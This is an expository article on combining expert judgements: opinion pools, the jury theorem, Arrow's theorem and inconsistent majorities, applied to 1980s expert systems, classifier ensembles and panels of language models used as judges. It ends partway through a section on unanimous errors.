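# Combining the Judgements of AI Systems: Votes, Pools and Consensus among Machine Experts

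## What it means to combine expert opinions, and what changes with machines

Combining expert opinions means turning several answers to one question into a single answer. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine three climate scientists who must report to a government on whether the world will warm by more than one degree Celsius over the next 20 years. One puts the probability at 0.3, another at 0.5 and the third at 0.7. To get a single figure, the government could take the plain average, 0.5, give more weight to the scientist with the best record, or multiply the figures together and rescale. Any such procedure is an aggregation rule. The experts whose opinions it combines form a panel, and each expert is a member.

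The theory of these rules goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s, and for most of its history the members were people. They can now be programs, such as the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, classifiers that learn from data, and the language models behind today's chatbots. The formulas work on numbers from any source, but the arguments for choosing one formula over another rest on assumptions about the members, and some of those assumptions do not hold well for programs.

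### Votes, probabilities and rankings

Experts can report their opinions as votes, probabilities or rankings. A vote picks one option. A probability also shows how sure the expert is. If two doctors favour surgery, one with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.99, a count of votes treats them alike. A ranking orders several options from best to worst but does not show how far apart they are.

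Even a simple vote can be decided by many different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as any function from combinations of votes to a collective decision. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight combinations of votes, so if a tie is also a possible outcome, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. These include majority rule, weighted majority rule, and what theorists call a dictatorship, which copies the vote of one fixed member. Always following the best expert's recommendation is a dictatorship in this sense, and with machines it is a serious alternative to voting.

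The choice of voting rule depends on its purpose. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) separates two aims of voting, which are to follow a fair procedure and to reach an answer that matches some underlying truth. Engineers who vote on whether a bridge will hold are trying to find a fact, while residents who vote on what colour to paint it are settling what the group wants. The boundary is not always clear. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann) gives the example of the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. Asking voters which outcome they prefer collects preferences, while asking which is better for the country looks like a question of fact. The ballot question was what the country "should" do, which could be either.

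The best rule for combining votes depends on what the vote is for. If the group is trying to establish a fact, members who are right more often deserve more weight, but if the vote settles what people want, the usual arguments for a rule are about fairness and welfare. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total welfare is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what that person stands to gain or lose.

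### Pooling probabilities

An opinion pool is an aggregation rule for probabilities. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here Pᵢ(A) is member i's probability for the event A, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If two members with equal weights assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the combined probability is 0.75.

The logarithmic pool, or geometric pool, multiplies. For each possible outcome ω it raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales by a constant c so that the outcomes sum to 1:

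P(ω) = c · P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

If two members answer 0.6 and 0.9 and each has a weight of one half, the geometric pool gives the event √(0.6 × 0.9), about 0.735, and its negation √(0.4 × 0.1), which is 0.2. Dividing 0.735 by the total of 0.935 gives about 0.79. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes this pool as an average of the experts' evidence, which explains why the result is above the simple average of 0.75. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 takes more evidence than moving from 0.6 to 0.7, so the more confident member has more influence. However, a single member who answers 0 forces the pool to 0, whatever the others answer, so Dietrich and List define it only for members who give every outcome some chance.

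Neither pool is simply right, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) was already reviewing rival proposals. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool both leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. It also does well in practice, often better than more elaborate methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

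The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the members update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose that, after the two members have answered 0.6 and 0.9, a test result arrives that is twice as likely if the event is true as if it is false. If each member updates first, their probabilities become 0.75 and about 0.947, and the linear pool gives 0.849. If they pool first, the linear pool gives 0.75, which the update raises to 0.857. Whoever controls the timing of the news can therefore shift the result. The logarithmic pool gives 0.880 in either order. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, no other pool has this property.

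Dietrich and List point out that both pools return 0.9 when every member answers 0.9, which is sensible if the members all have the same information. But if each member reached 0.9 from private evidence, the group knows more than any one member, and the collective probability should be higher than 0.9. They then recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking roots. With a prior of 0.5, this combines 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.93. The right pool therefore depends on how much the members' information overlaps, which is hard to determine for language models.

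### The jury theorem

The central result on voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes a question with two answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters who each choose one. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The voters also err independently, meaning that, given the true answer, whether one voter is wrong doesn't affect the probability that another is wrong. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

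At p = 0.7, three voters are all right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With nine voters, that probability rises to about 0.90. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352 for three voters and 0.267 for nine. With more than two possible answers, voters can be less accurate. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that each voter only needs to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one.

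Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that anything that affects several voters at once, such as misleading evidence or an overheated courtroom, can break the independence assumption. In one of their examples, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the CCTV footage, so most jurors will get the case wrong for the same reason. Looking only at cases with such footage might restore independence, but the competence assumption then fails, because a juror is usually mistaken in those cases. They conclude that nobody can justify both assumptions at once. Their own version of the theorem has a weaker requirement: a voter's accuracy on a random question must be at least as likely to lie a given distance above one half as the same distance below. Larger groups then still do better, but their accuracy levels off short of certainty.

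Suppose every voter is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, where the evidence misleads. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three such voters is right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if their errors were independent. With nine voters, the figures are 82% and 90%. No panel can exceed 83.3%, because the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

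### Arrow's theorem

Rankings raise a different problem, which Condorcet also found. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third ranks them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The rule must accept every possible set of individual rankings, always return a complete and consistent group ranking, and give no member the final word. It must also rank x above y whenever every member does, and its ranking of x and y must depend only on how the members rank those two.

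Arrow had preferences in mind, but his result holds for orderings of any kind, including experts' rankings of hypotheses from most to least plausible. It therefore also applies to a panel trying to establish a fact if its members report only rankings. One way to avoid this is to ask them for more information, such as probabilities.

### Three kinds of machine expert

An expert system is a program that applies rules written by people. Researchers at Stanford built a well-known one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge and gave each conclusion a number showing how strongly the rules supported it. When two such systems disagree, one can usually trace the disagreement to particular rules.

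Engineers train a classifier on thousands of labelled cases, such as tissue images that pathologists have marked as healthy or cancerous. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match the given ones as closely as possible. Voting among classifiers is routine in machine learning. Karge notes that such ensembles typically outperform single models, and cites colon cancer detection as one application. Engineers can also make the members differ on purpose, for instance by training each on a different part of the data.

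A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and further training turns it into a program that answers questions. The same model can suggest a diagnosis, forecast an election or grade an essay. Models also commonly judge the output of other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes how researchers who worried about the biases of any single judge turned to panels of different models that vote. A panel member may be a separate model or another run of the same one, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can give different answers each time.

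### What changes when the expert is a program

A hospital that wants nine opinions from people has to find nine doctors, whereas it could make nine thousand copies of a program the same day. But an exact copy with the same settings and input should return the same answer, so the extra votes add no information. The jury theorem is about independent voters, so it gives no reason to expect that adding such copies will make the majority more accurate.

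Repeated questioning is a partial remedy. A language model can start afresh each time it is asked the same question, and its answers vary, whereas a doctor remembers the first answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 questions that people find easy to 18 models, six times each. The best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but noticeably less reliable when they had to be right every time. On average, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on only some of them. A vote across runs can correct some errors of the second kind, but not the first.

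Programs are also much easier to test than people. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, collected the judgements of 73 experts for the World Health Organization and weighted them by their performance on questions with known answers. The method typically uses between eight and fifteen such questions. Kohli tested nine language models on 1,000 items from each of three datasets, far more than a busy epidemiologist could answer. For a yes-or-no expert whose true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the measured score is about 14 percentage points after ten questions and 1.4 after a thousand. The comparison is rough, since the food experts gave ranges instead of yes-or-no answers. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which extra questions made little difference to the weights. Testing cannot guarantee that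 a person's or program's good score will carry over to a different subject, so the food study drew its test questions from the experts' own field.

Language models from rival companies also learn from much of the same public text by similar methods, which can make their judgements dependent. Human experts share sources too, as when doctors read the same textbooks or jurors hear the same witnesses, but outsiders can rarely check how much the models' training overlaps. Kelly and colleagues wrote each of their questions in four versions that kept the task and changed the surface details. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced 11 failures. Because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, this result shows that models from different companies can fail on the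 same version, but not how often this happens.

A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from identical data under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. The results differed between prompts, even though each prompt could give highly stable results over repeated runs, so repeating a single prompt would not have revealed the difference. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because the prompts placed slightly different emphasis on the criteria. There is also no obvious way to improve the wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for model judges on six features of wording, such as whether the prompt cast the model as an expert, and none consistently raised agreement between models. People are sensitive to wording too, but in a machine panel it is probably best to treat each member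 as a model together with its prompt.

Finally, neither law nor ordinary practice treats a program as a person whose interests count. Residents get a vote on their bridge because they will have to live with it. A language model won't, and on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning, a voter with nothing at stake has a weight of zero. This is no obstacle when a panel is looking for a fact, just as people can rely on a thermometer even though it has no interests. When the panel is meant to settle what people want, a machine's vote can at most be evidence about them, and whether it is good evidence is a separate dispute.

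### Jury or echo

There are two opposed views of what a panel of machines is worth. The first is that it works like a jury. Models are cheap and easy to test, they come from competing companies, and if their mistakes differ, a vote should cancel many of them. In support, Kohli cites Verga and colleagues, who found in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets.

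On the second view, a panel of similar machines is worth very few experts, however many machines it has. Kohli estimates that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. *SLMJury* (2026) supports this view with small models, where the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. These results conflict with the 2024 study less than they seem to. By Kohli's account, that study compared panels with the average judge, which is much easier to beat than the best one. The fair comparison depends on whether anyone can identify the best judge in advance.

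Most of the questions that divide the two sides can be tested. One is how often models make the same mistake on the same question. If they often do, a better rule than majority voting might compensate, or the models' answers might lack the information needed to correct the mistake. Disagreement among models might at least be a warning that an answer is doubtful, but it is unclear how much agreement should increase confidence in an answer. It is also unclear whether models do better when they confer first or whether discussion mainly spreads errors. Accuracy tests will not settle whether agreement among machines has any bearing on what people ought to value.

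## Combining the verdicts of expert systems

An expert system usually held the knowledge of one specialist. Some builders wanted to draw on several, and Trice and Davis (1989), in *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition*, describe how these builders handled disagreement. They could appoint a "knowledge czar" with the last word in any dispute, or tell the experts to reach agreement by themselves. Researchers who wanted something more systematic borrowed voting, averaging and the Delphi technique from human groups. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects the experts' opinions and reasons, summarises the disagreements and sends the summary back to them. *Preference-Based Decision Making for Cooperative Knowledge-Based Systems* applied social choice theory to joint decisions among several systems.

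Builders could combine experts' opinions while writing the program or while running it. O'Leary, in *Identifying Conflicting Probabilistic Knowledge in Multiple Knowledge Base Systems* (1999), cites an auditing program whose developers took weights for each rule from four sources and averaged them in advance, so its users never saw the disagreement. LeClair's 1985 system kept the experts separate and let the user choose one or average them. Trice and Davis thought it premature to combine answers before comparing the reasoning behind them, and wrote a program to mediate between two experts' sets of rules.

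### Locating a disagreement

René Reboh had already worked on this problem in Prospector, a program that gave advice on mineral exploration. Each of its rules linked evidence to a hypothesis, with numbers for how strongly the evidence counted. Reboh (1983), in *Extracting Useful Advice from Conflicting Expertise*, presents an automatic method for finding where experts' models disagree and why. The method combines techniques for evaluating a system's performance with the explanation facility common in expert systems, which lets a user trace how the evidence led to a conclusion. The user then decides which expert to follow.

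Suppose two geologists' models put the chance of copper at a site at 0.8 and 0.2. The average, 0.5, doesn't show why they differ. By tracing both conclusions back, the user might find that the models differ only in the weight they give to one type of altered rock, and could then ask which geologist knows that type better.

According to O'Leary, Reboh counted rules as conflicting when their strengths conflicted. When Prospector found two such rules with the same conditions and the same conclusions, it flagged an inconsistency, which the engineer had to resolve by talking to the experts. This kind of check can miss a conflict between experts who use different words for the same thing.

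### The limits of averaging

Berenstein and Kanal (1985) presented *Consensus Rules*, a paper on the theory of opinion pools, at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. They surveyed general results on the limits of any such pool and described the mathematical properties of several linear pools.

In 1981 McConway published a limit of this kind that again leaves only the linear pool, a weighted average. A panel might combine its members' probabilities for three diseases and then add two of the results together under the label "malignant", or it might add first and combine afterwards. With three or more possibilities, only a weighted average always gives the same result in either order.

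However, weighted averages do not preserve the independence that many expert systems assumed. Suppose two experts believe that two symptoms occur independently. The first gives each symptom a probability of 0.2 and the second gives each 0.8. Their probabilities for both symptoms together are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. But the average for each symptom is 0.5, so if the symptoms were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The combined opinion therefore contains a link between the symptoms that both experts deny. The result also depends on whether the builder averages the experts' inputs, which gives 0.25, or their conclusions, which gives 0.34.

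### A simulated panel and a real one

Ng and Abramson (1992), in *Consensus diagnosis*, compared several aggregation rules by simulation. They started with an "oracle", which formed an opinion about competing hypotheses from universal background knowledge and all the available information about the case. They created each contributor by perturbing the oracle's opinion by an amount that depended on the contributor's expertise. Then they measured how well each rule recovered the oracle's opinion from those of the contributors. The panels had two to ten members, who chose among two to ten hypotheses. Ng and Abramson concluded that "small, simple methods work best" for panels like these.

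The study's design probably favoured simple rules. No contributor had private evidence, so a rule only had to remove noise, which averaging does well when errors are independent. Ng and Abramson describe how expertise affected the size of a perturbation but mention no error shared by several contributors. This suggests that they drew the perturbations separately, which would make the errors independent. In that case, the average of ten equally good contributors has a typical error about 32% as large as one contributor's. If half the variance of each contributor's error had been shared by all ten, the figure would have been about 74%.

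Ng and Abramson (1994), in *Probabilistic multi-knowledge-base systems*, went on to design a program that draws on several experts' knowledge bases to help a decision-maker reach a consensus diagnosis. Their small family of prototypes for diseases of the lymph system extended work on Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node tissue. According to a review of the paper, Ng and Abramson expected the design to work wherever all contributors act in good faith towards the same goal, the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and every contributor gives probabilities.

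O'Leary reprints the probabilities that two experts gave for 13 links between diseases and a feature. On nine links they nearly agree, and on the other four they clash. The sharpest clash is over how many lacunar cells, an abnormal cell type, a slide should show in one disease:

| | Absent | Rare | Few | Many | Striking | Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
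| Expert 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The system generally averaged the experts' probabilities. In this case, the average for sheets of cells is 0.5, because one expert gave that category a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0. A logarithmic pool would give no answer, because each category received a zero from at least one expert.

O'Leary therefore proposed a test for conflict before combining. It adds up each expert's probabilities from the lowest category to the highest and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. The gap is 1.0 in this example and at most 0.10 on the nine links where the experts nearly agree. A large gap may come from a mistake in one entry or from two schools of thought, or it may mean that more knowledge is needed. In each case, the average is unlikely to be what either expert meant.

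### Certainty factors

MYCIN's builders called the number attached to each conclusion a certainty factor. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the combined factor is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That may be reasonable if the rules draw on separate findings. If both rest on the same laboratory result, the second rule adds no evidence, but the formula still gives 0.8. Three copies of a rule with a factor of 0.6 would give 0.936.

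Pathfinder's builders dealt with the most obvious cases of double counting by hand. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (a paper from the late 1980s, posted online in 2013) gives the example of dead tissue in a lymph node. Its extent and distribution are closely related, so the builders merged them into one feature with four possible values. Merging features this way requires someone to know which pieces of evidence overlap.

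It is less clear how much the formula mattered in practice. Ng and Abramson's *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (written around 1990, posted in 2013) cites an analysis in which MYCIN generally made the same diagnoses with its certainty factors switched off. But the formula made a visible difference in Pathfinder, which at first combined evidence with the same formula as certainty factors. Heckerman's team switched to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who had supplied the knowledge, and after a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" A formal comparison also favoured Bayes' theorem, though Heckerman warned against extending the result to other fields.

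That comparison does not measure the harm done by overlapping evidence, because all the methods assumed some form of independence. Heckerman says in his retrospective *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that the team knew the assumption was inaccurate and that the system worked well anyway. One likely reason is that double counting can exaggerate a system's confidence without changing which disease it ranks first. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues tested Prospector's method on computer-generated problems in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (another early paper posted in 2013). The method was generally accurate on problems that fitted its assumptions, but even on those it did worse under some conditions.

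### Dempster's rule

Another method came from the statistician Arthur Dempster. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among the hypotheses, or among sets of hypotheses if it cannot tell them apart. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every share from one by every share from the other, discards the products for pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

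Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the rule with an example of two doctors. Both give a brain tumour 0.01, but the first gives meningitis 0.99 and the second gives concussion 0.99. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as contradictory and rescales 0.0001 to 1, so the combined result is certainty of a tumour that both doctors considered very unlikely.

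*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) describes combination in a way that explains the result. Every expert in one group forms a committee of two with every expert in the other, and, in the simplest version, each committee keeps only what both members consider possible. If each of Zadeh's doctors is replaced by 100 experts, 99 backing that doctor's main diagnosis and one backing the tumour, then 9,999 of the 10,000 committees have no diagnosis in common. The rule ignores them, so the answer comes from the one committee whose members both back the tumour.

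Defenders of the rule can reply that if meningitis and concussion really are both impossible, as the doctors' judgements together imply, only the tumour is left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result, so the problem comes partly from the zeros the doctors assigned. Suppose each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis, 0.01 to the other doctor's and 0.01 to the tumour. These small changes lower the rule's result for the tumour from 1 to about 0.005 and give meningitis and concussion about 0.497 each. The rescaling also removes any sign of how strongly the sources disagreed, and the rule assumes that they are independent. Heckerman notes that in a simple case the rule reduces to MYCIN's formula, so it can count the same evidence twice, as that formula does.

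### When consistent systems give an inconsistent majority

Systems that reason by rules pose a further problem, because a panel has to combine their premises as well as their conclusions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example about the year 2050 that applies equally to people and programs. Statement p is that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration. The rule p → q is that if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free, and q is that it will be ice-free. Three systems could answer as follows:

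| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | True | True | True |
| System 2 | True | False | False |
| System 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each system is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts that p implies q, and rejects q.

Numerical estimates can fail in the same way. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. The average estimates are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion. The medians are inconsistent too, since they imply a GDP of €2,756 billion but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. List says in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) that the findings also matter for AI systems in which several agents pool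 information.

Dietrich and List prove that the problem goes beyond these rules. When three or more questions are connected in this way, no aggregation rule can meet six conditions at once. The conditions require a rule to accept every combination of consistent judgements, return a consistent result and treat all members alike. When the panel splits between two complete sets of judgements, the rule must not favour either set for its content. It must also settle each question only from the answers to that question, and its result must stay the same if one more member adopts it. Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to give up.

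Premise-based voting drops the requirement to settle each question separately. The panel votes on p and on p → q, and derives q by logic. Here it concludes that the Arctic will be ice-free, although two of the three systems rejected that conclusion. Someone has to decide which statements count as premises, and a different choice can change the result. In the GDP example, output per worker and the number of workers are natural premises. When many variables affect one another, as in the climate, there may be no clear choice.

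Premise-based voting also changes which errors are likely. Suppose a conclusion holds only if two premises are both true, and each of three systems judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, with all errors independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion with probability 0.61, compared with 0.49 for voting directly on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, direct voting is right more often, with probability 0.89 compared with 0.83 for voting on the premises. This is a reason to vote on the premises when the main concern is missing a true conclusion, and on the conclusion when it is false alarms.

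Belief merging instead looks for the consistent set of judgements closest to all the members' judgements taken together. One way to measure distance is to count the statements on which two sets differ. Counting all three columns of the table gives a tie, because each system's answers have a total of four differences from those of the other two. But the truth or falsity of p and q determines that of p → q, so one could count only p and q. The closest set is then "p true, q false", with two differences in total, which makes the rule p → q false although two of the three systems accept it. The answer therefore depends on how one measures distance. Finding it can also be slow, because n independent yes-or-no statements have 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is more than a million for 20 statements.

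Both remedies also make the panel easier to manipulate, because a member can sometimes shift the result on one question by misreporting its answer to another. Although a program has no interests of its own to advance, the company that supplies it may have some.

The median is safe in one situation, when the experts line up so that the same one is in the middle on every question. The median then copies that expert's consistent answers. Panels often will not line up this way. In the GDP example, the expert with the lowest estimate of output per worker also had the highest estimate of the number of workers.

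### Which results depend on independent errors

Certainty factors and Dempster's rule need independent evidence. Trice and Davis say that averaging makes no sense unless the experts' errors are randomly distributed. Reboh's search for the source of a disagreement, O'Leary's test for conflict and the inconsistent majority don't depend on independent errors.

Voting is the clearest case. O'Leary, in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems* (a 1990s paper, posted online in 2013), applied Condorcet's formula to a program that polls several others on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a plane should land, and follows the majority. O'Leary also used earlier work by Margolis to ask when weaker programs should join a panel. If the existing members are right 90% of the time, any number of newcomers should join as long as they are right more than 82% of the time. For members who are right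 70% of the time, the threshold is 62%. Programs that are right only 51% of the time could also help a panel of 30 such members, but only if several hundred joined. O'Leary relaxed the assumptions that all programs are equally accurate and that both answers are equally likely beforehand, but still assumed that programs decide independently, so the thresholds don't apply if newcomers repeat the existing members' mistakes.

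Dietrich and List show that if panel members err independently and are sufficiently reliable on every question, the chance of inconsistent majority verdicts falls towards zero as the panel grows, because the majority verdicts tend towards the truth, which is consistent. Both authors call these assumptions "very unrealistic".

Ng and Abramson's sensitivity study of Pathfinder suggests how a panel of expert systems could all make the same mistake. They added random noise to the program's probabilities and ran it on 60 classic cases. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 98.3% to 61.0%, although a follow-up study found that slight variations had little effect. Diagnoses that draw on many features held up better than the diagnosis of hairy cell leukaemia, which rests entirely on the presence of hairy cells. Wrong probabilities for that one feature can be enough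 to miss the disease. If every system on a panel took its probabilities for hairy cells from the same mistaken source, they could all miss it, and a vote would not correct the error.

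## The case for treating a panel of models as a jury

A vote cannot correct a mistake that every member makes, so the case for a machine jury depends on the members making different mistakes. Supporters argue that separately trained models do this without being designed to, because their developers use somewhat different data and methods. The models therefore fail on different questions. When several fail on the same question, they often give different wrong answers, while those that succeed agree on the right one.

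### Neural network ensembles

The argument is older than language models. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) applied it to neural networks, which are classifiers with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Two networks that learn from the same examples but start from different random weights usually end up with different final weights, and so misclassify different inputs. Hansen and Salamon combined several such networks by majority vote. They used cross-validation, which tests a network on examples held back from its training, to choose good settings for a single network, and then reduced the remaining error with an ensemble of similar networks.

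Condorcet's formula shows that if seven networks are each wrong on 20% of inputs and err independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 3%. Real networks gain less from voting because some inputs are hard for all of them, such as a 7 written so badly that every network reads it as a 1.

Hansen, Liisberg and Salamon (1992), in *Ensemble methods for handwritten digit recognition*, made their networks differ by having them take input from randomly chosen parts of each image. The group's consensus was more accurate than the best single network.

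### Two ways of voting with language models

Researchers have applied the idea to language models in two forms. The first is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A single model solves the same problem several times, and the most common final answer wins. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and gets the correct answer, 42, in four of them, while the other six produce six different wrong numbers. The vote returns 42, although the model was right less than half the time. But if the model repeats the same mistake on most attempts, the vote returns the wrong answer.

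The second form is a panel of different models that judge other models' work. In 2024, Verga and colleagues replaced one large judge with three smaller models from different companies and combined their scores. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as the large judge and showed less bias towards answers from related models.

### What a panel has to beat

Studies compare panels with different baselines, and some baselines are easier to beat than others. When a panel averages numbers, its error can never be larger than the average error of its members. Suppose the true value is 100 and two models guess 80 and 130. Their errors are 20 and 30, which average 25, but the average guess is 105, an error of only 5. If they guess 120 and 130 instead, the average guess is 125, and its error of 25 equals the average error. Averaging beats the average member only when the guesses fall on both sides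 of the truth. Since the panel can't do worse than its average member, only the size of the improvement is informative. This guarantee doesn't extend to majority votes, which can be less accurate than the average member.

It is harder for a panel to beat its best member than its average member. It may also be too strict a test, because researchers usually identify the best member from the same questions they use to test the panel, so the best member's score is partly luck. For someone who cannot tell in advance which model is best, the average member is the fair comparison.

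Some panels of judges pass the harder test of beating their best member. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), juries of models checked worked solutions, and their score balanced performance on correct and faulty work. Juries of open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 10.8 to 15.4 points above their best member. These juries discussed the cases before giving a verdict, so voting alone may not explain the gain. A jury of leading models without GPT-5.4, the strongest of them, scored 81.7, 8 points above its best member. Weighting the votes can also help. The weighted jury in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) was right 76.9% of the time, against 75.0% for its best member. Other panels barely improve on their best member, as in *SLMJury*, or do worse.

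### Agreement as a check on reasoning

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares a panel with other ways of choosing among candidate answers. One model, Qwen3-235B, writes twelve solutions to each problem. The panel models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, come from three other developers, and each solves the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions. The method picks the candidate whose final answer matches the most panel answers, and breaks ties by how often the answer appears among the twelve.

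Liu compares this with self-consistency, which takes a vote among Qwen's own twelve answers, and with asking Qwen to score each of its solutions from 0 to 10. No method can be right when all twelve answers are wrong, so this limits the accuracy any method can reach. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method chose a correct answer.

| Test | Vote among the twelve | Qwen's own scores | Agreement with other models | Upper limit |
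|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA (198 graduate science questions) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 general knowledge questions) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but rests on many more problems, and the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. When DeepSeek generated the candidate solutions instead, the panel gained 20 points over self-consistency on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on GPQA. Liu also tested four reward models, trained specifically to score solutions. The best of them reached 95.6% on MATH-500, a point below the panel, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

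The other models may simply know more than Qwen, in which case choosing whichever candidate matched Claude's answer might have worked as well as consulting three models. To remove this advantage, Liu separately compared panels of different models with panels made by sampling each of those models repeatedly, so that the average accuracy of the members was the same. Variety alone made the mixed panels 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but on GPQA and AIME 2025 the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

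On AIME 2024, self-consistency with 32 answers from Qwen reached 43.3%, while four different models answering once each reached 70.0%. Liu attributes the difference to error correlation, which measures how strongly one member's errors are associated with another's, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.52 between models of the same family. Between families it averaged 0.47, which is still far from independence.

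At programming, the panel did worse than its best member, solving 90.9% of problems compared with 93.3%. Liu ran each model's program on the same inputs and chose one from the largest group with identical outputs. Liu accepts that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. The case for the jury is that users seldom know which member is strongest, and that they can use agreement to judge when to trust the answer. The chosen program passed the final tests on 95.2% of the 147 problems where all the programs behaved alike, but on only 52.9% of the 17 where they differed.

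Agreement can also save money. A user can ask two models first and consult the other two only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

Liu also tried using agreement to select training data. A small model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 when trained on its own solutions that matched a panel's consensus. It gained 5.5 points when trained on solutions known to be correct, and 1.5 when trained on solutions that matched its own majority answer. The panel had no advantage with a larger model, which gained 8.5 points using the panel's consensus and 9.0 using its own majority answer.

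### When every member agrees on a wrong answer

A unanimous mistake is the worst case for this method, because nothing in the votes gives it away. It requires two things: every member must be wrong, and all of them must give the same wrong answer. Liu writes its probability for a panel of M models as

P(unanimous and wrong) = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is a model's chance of solving a problem, which varies by problem, and E is the average over problems. The second factor is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. The quantity s is the chance that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs.

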